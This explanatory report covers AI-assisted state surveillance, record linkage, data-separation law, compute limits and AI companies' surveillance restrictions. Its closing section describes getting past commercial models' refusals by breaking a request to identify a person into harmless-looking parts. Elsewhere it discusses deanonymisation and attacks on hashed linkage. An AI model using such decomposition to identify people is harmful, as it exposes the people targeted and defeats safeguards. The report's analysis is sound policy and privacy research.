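The platform looks less important in the Karakax List, a leaked file from a county in Hotan. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) sorts the reasons for 472 detentions into eight categories, with some people in more than one. Breaking birth control rules was the most common reason, and a notification from the platform came sixth. The difference comes partly from how officials compiled the lists. The platform had flagged everyone on the Aksu List, while the Karakax List covers families with a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. An official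 in Karakax might also have recorded the behavior behind a flag without mentioning the platform. Neither list can show how many of Xinjiang's detainees the platform selected.

Many of the reasons recorded in Karakax required no advanced software. Officials labeled 116 people "untrustworthy", 98 of them as members of a group defined by decade of birth. A Chinese ID number contains a birth date, so a clerk could find such people with a spreadsheet. Other entries record an official's opinion, such as that a person's "thinking is hard to grasp".

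This also limits what a better model could have done. Someone can count SAVE's mistakes and try to reduce them because each voter it flags either is or isn't a citizen, but there is no such fact to check when the state detains people for being untrustworthy. A better model could have predicted more accurately whom officials would want to detain, without making the detentions any more justified.

### What face and plate recognition added

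The platform used machine learning to recognize faces and license plates. Equipment at some checkpoints could identify people by their ID card, face or phone signals, often without them knowing that it was reading their phone. The app could also compare a person's face with the photo on an ID card, which is easier than searching a large gallery. The police had less need for good face recognition because they forced people to carry ID cards.

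Cameras matter more where nobody has to show an ID card, because they can record thousands of cars and faces that officers would never have time to write down. Even there, other data can help identify people whose faces the cameras can't see. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 police identified and visited people who had covered their faces at protests against COVID-19 lockdowns. Police probably used phone records, since Chinese police had been combining phone trackers with cameras for years.

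In the documented parts of the platform, recognition software mostly helped to collect data, while joined records supplied the grounds for suspicion. The command could have produced its list of 40,557 Kuai Ya users without face recognition, though it would have lost some sightings of people. If the records had not been joined, a camera might still have identified a passerby, but police would have had little reason to send an officer after her. This comparison applies to the rules visible in 2017 and might change if the central system turned out to rely on a learned model.

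### The officers behind the platform

The platform also needed many people. From 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit and monitor residents. In February 2017, Hotan's party leadership made each official, village police officer and work team member responsible for 40 households. They visited homes during the day and met in the evening to discuss whom they found suspicious.

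Zenz describes the relationship between these teams and the platform as circular. Officers entered what they learned on home visits, the platform combined it with other records and flagged people, and officers then investigated those people. The teams also found targets themselves. In one village of 154 households, notifications from higher levels and the team's own inquiries raised the number of people in camps from 6 to 21 in the first part of 2017. The number in criminal detention rose from 6 to 16.

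This labor introduced errors into the data. Among 1,815 ID numbers in the Karakax List, Zenz found 29 with the wrong number of digits, probably because someone had typed them by hand. Simple software could have caught these mistakes, since every valid number has 18 digits. False answers are harder to catch. An official told Human Rights Watch that when the platform lost track of a villager, officers would ask him a leading question, such as whether he had been working in his fields. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official said that officers had too many tasks to investigate each one seriously and that "nobody is doing this work properly".

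The same official said that local arrest quotas had earlier led officers to detain drunkards, people who argued with neighbors and people they considered lazy. The camps ran out of room, so the government built more. By mid-2018, officers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. This is one person's account, and policy may have changed as well as morale, but it suggests that the number of detentions depended heavily on quotas, space and officers' willingness to act. More data or a better model would have flagged more people, and these officers would have cleared them by asking leading questions.

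The app was also meant to control officers. It scored their performance and logged their location when they filed a report. The location could prove that an officer had gone to a house, but not that he had questioned anyone there honestly.

### Language models since 2025

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on organization than on technology, and this evidence fits his argument well. The technology also appears more fragmented than its reputation suggests. When someone went off-grid, officers could record in the app that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that a platform connected to similar systems elsewhere in China would presumably already have had this information. Ryan and colleagues, who work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, say that combining and analyzing data across departments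 and localities is at least as hard as collecting it.

Chinese officials hope AI will help with that. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city, was using the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help process information. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features. None of the announcements that Ryan and colleagues describe includes the number of people found or a comparison with the old system.

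ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* says that China has used language models and other generative AI to "supercharge" surveillance. The underlying report is more cautious, saying that City Brains and related surveillance networks are still at a fairly early stage with generative AI. It also warns that police and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues did not try to verify each claim.

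Government tenders are more specific than these announcements, but they show only what officials wanted to buy. In 2023, a town in Shanghai sought software that could spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. In January 2020, the city of Yinchuan, outside Xinjiang, bought its own IJOP from the company that built the original, for about $43 million. Human Rights Watch could not determine how Yinchuan uses it.

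The best-documented system in the ASPI report, Shanghai's "206 System", predates current language models. It advises police, prosecutors and courts on criminal cases. Two academics with inside access used data from 2018 to 2021 to confirm that decisions on arrest, bail and home surveillance drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy. Here too, much of the system's power came from joining records about a person, though outsiders can't tell how much its scoring method added.

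The evidence that AI has changed censorship is stronger. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell software that scans posts and deletes banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still needed people to make political and cultural judgments. Job advertisements are better evidence of a system's limits than a vendor's brochure, because companies have little reason to pay reviewers they don't need.

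Language models could add most in Xinjiang by interpreting what people say, which the platform's simple rules can't do. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were not good enough at Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages for this kind of monitoring. The Chinese government is therefore funding models that can analyze text, audio and video in those languages, and has begun testing some of them. Police would still need officers to visit the people these models flagged.

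## Keeping databases apart

Police in Xinjiang could join records from gas stations, checkpoints and homes because the same ID number appeared in all of them and the police were free to combine them. Data separation removes the shared identifier, the freedom to combine records, or both. In principle it works against any software, since even the best model cannot link records it cannot read. In practice, its effect depends on whether a searcher can get the same information elsewhere and whether the data is separated before anyone copies it.

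### Six kinds of barrier

| Barrier | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting a record | Every later use, including theft | Useful purposes lose the record too |
| Deleting records | Searches after the deletion | Copies made earlier |
| Withholding shared identifiers | Matching by number | Matching by name, birth date and address |
| Purpose limits | Use for an unrelated task | Vague purposes and later laws |
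| Approval for each search | Searches of whole populations | Officials who approve without checking |
| Limits on bulk export and scraping | Copying a whole file to analyze elsewhere | Slow copying, or copying through many accounts |

Not collecting a record protects people from today's officials, future governments and thieves. Purpose limits and approval requirements protect people only while officials follow them or a court enforces them.

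Limits on bulk searches can be very effective, but only if they are strict. If SAVE accepted one search a minute around the clock, checking the 18 million voters in Texas would take 34 years. At one search a second it would take seven months, which a determined state might accept.

### American law against a national data bank

In the 1960s, U.S. officials proposed a computerized center that would combine different agencies' files on each person, probably by Social Security number. Public outcry led to congressional hearings and then to the Privacy Act of 1974, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Congress wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to compile a dossier on every citizen.

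The act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without written consent unless one of 13 exceptions applies. One exception covers employees of the same agency who need the record for their work. Another covers a "routine use", which the agency must announce in advance and which must be compatible with the reason it collected the record. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match their files by computer. The amendment also includes a clause stating that nothing in it authorizes a "national data bank" or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. That clause does not itself ban either one, so someone challenging a new database must usually find another provision that forbids it.

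The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) describes several gaps in the act. The act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people ICE is looking for. It covers only systems from which an agency retrieves information by name or another personal identifier. An agency that used a language model to search case notes only by topic might argue that the act did not apply, even if the answers named people.

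Enforcement is weak as well. People can sue for damages if an agency intentionally or willfully disclosed their records in violation of the act, but the act doesn't let a court order the agency to stop. Most plaintiffs therefore sue under a general law on agency decisions. To stop the sharing while the case continues, they must show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Several courts have refused to stop it at that stage because the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials were about to publish or misuse the records.

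### The 2025 consolidation and the lawsuits

The White House's March 2025 order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, aimed to remove many of the barriers to data sharing that agencies had set up themselves. It gave agencies 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified records. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data held by outside companies. The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so it did not repeal the Privacy Act. In December 2025, a House member introduced a bill, *H.R. 6749*, that would write the order into law.

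*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) divides what followed into three waves. In the first, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led by Elon Musk, sought access to databases across the government. In the second, agencies shared data with ICE. In the third, the government tried to use combined data to remove people from state voter rolls.

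The lawsuits have had mixed results. On October 20, 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by opening millions of federal employees' records to DOGE. Judge Denise Cote found no support in the record for the government's explanation that it was modernizing its technology. The ruling came 21 months after the disclosures began. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, notes that by then many DOGE staff had left and the agency had withdrawn their access. The court has not yet decided on a remedy.

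In the Social Security case, a judge had issued an early order that let DOGE staff see only limited, anonymized data, and only if they had training and vetting, according to MeriTalk. The Supreme Court suspended that order in June 2025, and a federal appeals court overturned it in April 2026 because the unions and retirees who sued had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The appeals court accepted that they had the right to sue.

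By then the government had admitted that its earlier account was wrong. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share Social Security data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. DOGE staff had also used an unauthorized server, and the Social Security Administration still did not know everything they had seen or shared. The appeals court called these admissions "alarming" but left them for the lower court to consider, because they were not in the record when the order was issued.

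Other statutes may also override privacy laws. A 1996 immigration law bars government entities and officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. In its September 2026 order on SAVE, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority concluded that this provision probably overrides the Privacy Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law limits what officials may do, and that when a statute keeps records confidential, no official is restricting anything. The majority called this distinction illusory. If its view prevails, a general privacy law gives little protection wherever Congress has passed a stronger law on a particular kind of information. The reasoning concerns citizenship and immigration status, so it does not obviously extend to medical or employment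 records.

The effect could reach well beyond voter rolls. Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026) reports that a March 2026 executive order told DHS and the Social Security Administration to use SAVE to create "State Citizenship Lists". NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) says the ruling lets the administration use SAVE to make these lists of each state's adult citizens.

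The federal government has had less success when it needed the states to hand over the data. The Justice Department tried to collect unredacted voter files and check them against immigration databases. A federal judge in Washington struck down the policy in October 2026 because the voting laws it relied on were meant to protect the right to vote, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. News From The States described the effort as having "mostly failed" in the headline of *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). A federal agency has to persuade or sue each reluctant state when the 50 states hold separate files, but a single order may be enough if one federal agency holds everything.

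### Germany's limits on data and methods

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered both data and software in a case about police in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Laws in both states let police link separate databases and analyze them together to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform that uses Palantir's software. Police in Hamburg had not yet used the power. In February 2023, the court ruled both laws unconstitutional.

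The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains the reasoning in two steps. The court first looked at how police had obtained the data. Police may reuse a record for a new purpose only if that purpose is about as important as one that would have justified collecting the record. Police therefore need a stronger justification to reuse information from a bugged home than information from a routine report.

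The court then treated the analysis as a separate intrusion, because it can produce knowledge that no single record contains. The severity of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. Methods are more intrusive if they reveal more about a person, make more mistakes, or produce conclusions that are hard to trace. The two laws limited neither the data nor the method. They let police include data on people who were not suspected of anything, and their wording allowed self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous someone was. The states did not have such technology, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted.

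Lawmakers can therefore choose whether to limit the data, the methods or both. If they allow broad data and powerful methods, police need evidence of an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If they restrict both so tightly that the software reveals no more than officers could realistically have found by slower work, the rules on reusing data may be enough. The court disagrees here with Bankston and Soltani, who would treat a tenfold drop in cost as a new intrusion even if the police learn nothing new. The German test is better at preventing new kinds of inference than familiar searches that have become cheap enough to use on everyone.

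The ruling changed the conditions for joining police data in Germany but did not end the practice. The court let Hesse keep using its platform, hessenDATA, until the end of September 2023, provided that officers explained each use in writing and left out data from phone taps, informants and long-term observation. Hesse passed a revised law that summer and kept the platform. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own planned system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), and Bavaria passed the law in 2024.

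### When separation works

A barrier between databases can withhold both the details that show which records belong together and the facts an agency wants to learn. Better software can often make up for missing details, but rarely for missing facts. Matching software might link a man's immigration file to his tax file without a shared ID number, but it can't read his new address in the tax file if the agency can't open that file.

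The earlier cases support this distinction. Better software could do little to improve SAVE without Social Security data, but a method from 1969 can link accurate files that share no identity number. Withholding details used for matching prevents links mainly when few other such details remain, as with the missing postal code in the search of 330 million people.

Language models most weaken the separation between databases when the records contain a lot of writing. They linked many Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles that shared no name or number with them. An agency's interview notes, complaints and case files may contain similar clues, so deleting the names will not reliably prevent a model from linking them. Short records, such as Google's anonymized searches, contain fewer clues. A rule that stops an agency from reading a second database protects against language models as well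 as older software, but publishing both databases with the names removed may not protect against language models.

Separation is also much weaker once the data has been copied. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports on disclosures in a lawsuit by Democratic-led states. A judge had limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and in September 2026 was still asking both sides to agree on whom the limits covered, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. Even after an order to stop sharing, someone has to find and delete each existing copy, including those on a contractor's computers. The Social Security Administration's uncertainty about what DOGE took shows how hard that can be.

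Some copied databases become less useful over time. If 10% of people move each year, a copied address file is 90% current after one year and 59% current after five. Cutting off updates gradually reduces an agency's ability to find people. Birth dates and Social Security numbers don't expire, so a copied list of them can help link records for decades.

### Buying the same data from brokers

An agency that cannot get a government file may be able to buy a substitute from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Brokers have sold location data from phone apps to the US military, and ICE agreed to buy taxpayer numbers after a court stopped the IRS from sharing addresses in bulk.

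Suppose a government file would give an agency current addresses for 60% of the people it wants, and a broker's file would do so for 30%. If the two succeed independently, an agency with both would find 72%. Closing the government file to the agency would lower that by 42 percentage points, and banning it from buying the broker's file would lower it by 12. Doing both would remove all 72 points, 18 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each barrier has less effect alone because the agency can still find some of the same people in the other file. A study that tested only one barrier would therefore underestimate what the two could do together.

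The broker estimate is the hardest to replace with a measured number. The commercial files in the census experiment were a poor match for the Bureau's, but they were from around 2010, and newer ones may be better. Even incomplete commercial data doubled the number of correct matches in the British survey test.

Members of Congress have tried to ban such purchases as part of a fight over Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. In April 2026, Rep. Warren Davidson, a Republican, proposed barring the whole federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, 2026). Later that month, the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 for three years without requiring warrants to search the collected data for information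 about Americans (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). The Senate blocked that bill. The House stopped another extension on June 11, when 19 Republicans joined 199 Democrats in opposing it (Free Press, *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers*, 2026).

Section 702 expired that month, but surveillance under it can continue until March 2027, according to Common Dreams. In November, Demand Progress' *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!* said the administration was trying to renew the law through the annual defense bill. The campaign group was still asking Congress to close the "data broker loophole", which let agencies buy data they would need a warrant to demand.

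The U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would combine a four-year extension with a ban on federal law enforcement buying personal data from brokers. Davidson's proposal covers more buyers. If only law enforcement were banned, another agency might buy the data and share it. Neither proposal would remove data agencies have already bought, and a federal purchasing ban would not stop private companies or foreign governments from using the same brokers.

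### What separation costs

Joined records also help governments do things that most people want. If someone claims unemployment benefits in two states under one identity, each state's file may look normal, and only comparing them reveals the fraud. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) describes the March order as a way to stop waste, fraud and abuse. Linked data can also save people from having to send one agency a document that another already holds, as when SAVE used passport records to clear citizens it had wrongly flagged.

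Research also depends on linking records. The English study of tuberculosis records linked patients across health files, and researchers who follow soldiers' health need to find out who has died. German police argue that information on terrorism and organized crime is spread across so many kinds of file that conventional searches are too slow in an emergency. The Constitutional Court agreed that analyzing the files together could find evidence that other methods would miss.

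Most of these uses require a specific comparison, not permanent access to everything. A benefits office can check its payment list against death records under a written agreement that limits what each side receives. The best argument for broader access is that investigators can't always predict which files will expose a new kind of fraud. But a larger collection can spread mistakes. EPIC says officials wrongly declared more than 4 million living people dead during the recent consolidation.

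Legal safeguards need not cause long delays. The Privacy Act requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice before it puts records to a new use, but DHS launched the new SAVE without that notice. A month for comment would have been a short delay for a system that went on to check tens of millions of voters, and naturalized citizens could have used that time to warn that the Social Security data was out of date.

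### Safeguards that allow some linking

Governments can make databases harder to link by replacing the numbers that identify people across them. Austria gives each branch of government a different number for the same person. Each is calculated from a central number in a way the branches can't reverse, so two branches can't join their files just by comparing numbers. The US Census Bureau replaces Social Security numbers with internal keys before researchers use its linked data. Anyone who has accurate names and birth dates can often match records without the keys, so these methods work best when the agency removes those details too.

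An agency can also answer a question without handing over the record. SAVE does not work this way. A state may upload only part of a voter's Social Security number, but the Social Security Administration then sends DHS the full number, along with the voter's name, birth date and citizenship status. A stricter system could return only "citizen", "not confirmed" or "no match". It would also need a cap on searches, because even short answers can reveal a lot if officials can ask without limit. For example, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one address among 100.

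Logs record who searched for whom and when. They can deter an officer from looking up a neighbor if somebody reads them. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the 60 million voter queries that states ran through SAVE, the review would take a million hours, which is a year's work for about 500 people. Software can pick out unusual searches for review, but it may not detect abuse that looks like ordinary work. Logs also don't show what happens after someone copies a file to another machine, such as DOGE's unauthorized server.

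Privacy-preserving linkage lets two organizations find the people they have in common without showing each other their full lists. The simplest version uses a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can directly reverse. Each organization hashes its Social Security numbers, and the two compare codes. This is weak because there are only a billion possible numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in seconds to see which number produces each code. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but anyone with the key can still do it, so the organizations need either a trusted third party to hold the key or a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which doesn't require them to share one.

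Hashing whole names creates another problem, since "Smith" and "Smyth" produce unrelated codes. Some systems therefore split each name into overlapping pairs of letters and encode the pairs. If the start and end of the word count as characters, each of these names has six pairs and they share four, which gives a similarity of 2 × 4 / 12, or 0.67. The codes can reveal a likely match despite the different spellings, but they also preserve patterns that an attacker can use. The most common surname code in a large American file probably stands for Smith, and an attacker can use that guess to work out the codes for other letter pairs. Staff who see only codes also can't check doubtful matches by eye, which makes errors harder to find.

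Even perfect cryptography doesn't control what list an agency enters or how it uses the result. An agency could enter a list of everyone in the country and learn who is in the other file, so a law or a third party still has to limit the list. If ICE used cryptographic matching to get addresses from Medicaid for people on its list, patients not on the list would keep their privacy, but officers could find the others as easily as if the two agencies had exchanged files.

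## Limiting compute and restricting models

Governments and AI companies can also limit the AI used for surveillance, without putting barriers between databases. Governments can limit computing power, or compute, by controlling who gets advanced chips. Companies can forbid surveillance uses of their models, train the models to refuse such requests, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules.

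### Training a model and running it

Training a leading AI model occupies many thousands of chips for months. Running the model takes far less compute per question, but an agency that asks about millions of people must run it millions of times. Limiting the compute for training therefore affects how capable models become, while limiting the compute for running them affects how many people an agency can cover with models that already exist.

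Rules on training usually set a compute threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a US rule from January 2025 that required a license to export the weights of AI models if their developers kept the weights private and training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

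Much surveillance software falls far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. Llama 3 8B, the basis of the Indian name matcher, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The Fellegi–Sunter method needs no such training.

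A limit on training compute would matter most for abilities that only the largest models have, such as recognizing a writer from one Reddit comment. If Claude Fable 5.2 improved on Claude Opus 5.5 at this because of extra compute rather than extra data about Reddit users, a limit that stopped Anthropic from training Fable 5.2 might have held the ability at Opus 5.5's level for a while.

### What it would cost to profile a population

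Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* later estimated that matching the performance of a recent top model costs about a fifth of the current top model's price. The last column of the table applies this estimate.

| People profiled | At $1 each | At $4 each | At a fifth of those prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 |
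| 1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $200,000 to $800,000 |
| 300 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $60 million to $240 million |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because part of the bill may be for web searches, which don't get cheaper when models do. All the figures are also prices per attempt, and the agent would fail for many people who post little or nothing online.

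A city police department could afford to profile 10,000 people, and a national agency could afford to profile a million. Profiling 300 million would cost enough that an agency might need to ask its legislature for the money, which would give lawmakers a chance to object.

### Tasks that need little compute and tasks that need a lot

Profiling by an AI agent is one of the most expensive ways to search for people. The table gives rough estimates for other tasks. An H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that AI companies have used widely.

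| Task | Rough compute needed |
|---|---|
| Link 300 million records to a national file | One processor core for eight hours |
| Run 10,000 face searches a day on 1.2 billion photos | 17 ordinary machines |
| Read every message that 300 million people send | 140 H100 chips |
| Watch a million cameras around the clock | 11,000 H100 chips |
| Send an AI agent to profile 300 million people in a year | 17,000 to 68,000 H100 chips |

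The linkage estimate assumes that a quick filter leaves 100 candidates per record and that the software compares a million pairs per second. The face estimate extrapolates from ROC's reported speed of 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. It excludes converting the photos to templates, which an agency does once for each algorithm. At one second per photo, a thousand processor cores would finish the conversion in two weeks.

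Suppose each person sends 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens each, and a model with 8 billion parameters processes them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Processing everyone's messages for a year would then take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the old training threshold. At $1 per million tokens, the price of a budget OpenAI model, this would cost $110 million a year. An agency that rented the 140 H100s needed at $2 an hour each would pay about $2.5 million, although a model that small would make more errors interpreting the messages.

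Video takes much more compute than text. In March 2025, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) put the price of having Google's Gemini analyze video at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that price, one camera running all day would cost $2.40 a day, and a million cameras would cost $876 million a year. If an hour of video becomes a million tokens, processing one camera's footage takes as much compute as reading the messages of 24,000 people.

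An agency can reduce that bill by analyzing one frame every ten seconds, or only the moments when something moves. Still photos are already very cheap to analyze. Stanley cites a programmer's calculation that Gemini could describe 68,000 pictures for $1.68, or about $25,000 for a billion. Stanley also says most commercial security cameras already have some analysis software. Older software recognizes a narrow set of objects, while the new models can search for almost anything a user describes. But a trade publication that tested one such product found some of its results impressive and others very bad.

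### What chip controls would catch

The United States controls advanced chips mainly to keep them from China, and Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

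"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Under the assumptions above, 760 chips could process every message sent by 1.6 billion people, which is more than the population of China. They could process video from only about 68,000 cameras, and profiling 300 million people with an AI agent would take them 23 to 90 years. The rule would therefore constrain mass video analysis and nationwide profiling by AI agents, but would hardly affect an agency that reads messages with a small model.

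Surveillance work is also easier to divide than training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, while a program that reads messages can process each one separately. The rule counts chips in different data centers together only if the centers are linked, meaning that they share work and data as one system. An agency might therefore rent 500 chips in each of several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit in all of them.

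BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that wrote earlier export rules, says the November rule came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, and does not mention surveillance. The rule applies equally to police contractors and game studios. A separate January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, could reveal more about customers. It requires applicants for certain chip licenses to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and requires the chips' recipients to screen for unauthorized remote users.

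None of these rules limits what American agencies do with chips in the United States. A domestic rule could, but it would have to distinguish surveillance from other work. A cloud company can easily measure how many chips a customer uses, but it may have trouble telling whether the customer is using 140 chips to read private messages or to answer questions for an airline.

The November rule also removed the January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. That control covered only closed models, so even if it had stayed, police in another country could still have downloaded an open one.

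### What AI companies forbid

A company that runs its own models can see what customers ask and can forbid particular uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Customers also may not profile people's private or sensitive information without permission, or predict from personal traits alone that someone will commit a crime. The wording may allow searches that combine public facts, such as a person's job, city and hobbies, none of which is private or sensitive alone.

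Police, military and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval to use its models for those purposes. The company can also grant exceptions to its other rules case by case. Its separate principles for national security work are stricter on one point, because OpenAI says there that it will not support the use of its tools for "mass domestic surveillance".

Anthropic has barred mass domestic surveillance in its military contracts and restricts who can be a customer. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2025, by contrast, Google dropped a public pledge not to pursue surveillance technology that violates international norms.

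Customer checks matter because a banned user can otherwise buy access through someone else. OpenAI now requires companies that resell direct access to its models to get its approval first. It also forbids customers from using its models' answers to train substitutes for those models. Without that rule, a surveillance contractor could pay for a strong model's answers, use them to train a smaller model, and run that model where OpenAI can't monitor it.

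### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The biggest test of these restrictions began in January 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic for "unrestricted use" of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work, and the department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning.

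The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. If that is right, a contract that permits only lawful uses already forbids such surveillance. Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with AI, because the government may legally buy the records that a model would assemble into profiles. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether large-scale analysis of purchased data counts as mass surveillance and whether a supplier should have any say in it.

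On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department then canceled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

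Two courts ruled differently on the label. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

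The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a problem for any company that wants its restrictions to work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. A written restriction with no technical enforcement would have caused less concern but prevented less.

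On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon found another supplier without waiting for the courts. On the day Hegseth issued his order, OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but has more safeguards than Anthropic's did. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own filters, and cleared OpenAI employees help oversee their use. OpenAI also says the contract refers to current surveillance law, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits.

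The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after criticism of the deal, OpenAI announced an additional clause that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. The clause includes much of what Anthropic wanted on purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement.

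Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" apply to Americans whose records happen to be in a large dataset. An analyst might ask a model to find every phone that visited a foreign embassy. Many of the phones might belong to Americans, and the analyst could say the search did not target Americans. OpenAI's filters and staff could detect a series of such searches, but outsiders would have trouble learning whether they did because the work is classified.

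The contract covers only the Defense Department. ICE and the officials who run SAVE belong to the Department of Homeland Security and would need OpenAI's approval under its general policy. Neither the tax match nor the SAVE overhaul required a language model.

### Ways around a refusal

A person who wants a model to identify somebody can divide the job into requests that look harmless, such as summarizing someone's interests, finding web pages about a particular research project, and ranking five people by how well they fit a description. Recruiters and journalists make similar requests every day. Li used this approach to get past the safeguards of commercial models when identifying scientists from Anthropic's interviews.

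Lermen and colleagues searched the same collection without dividing the task. Their agent refused or gave no answer in 22 of 33 cases, but they did not report refusals separately, so it is unclear how many identifications the safeguards prevented.

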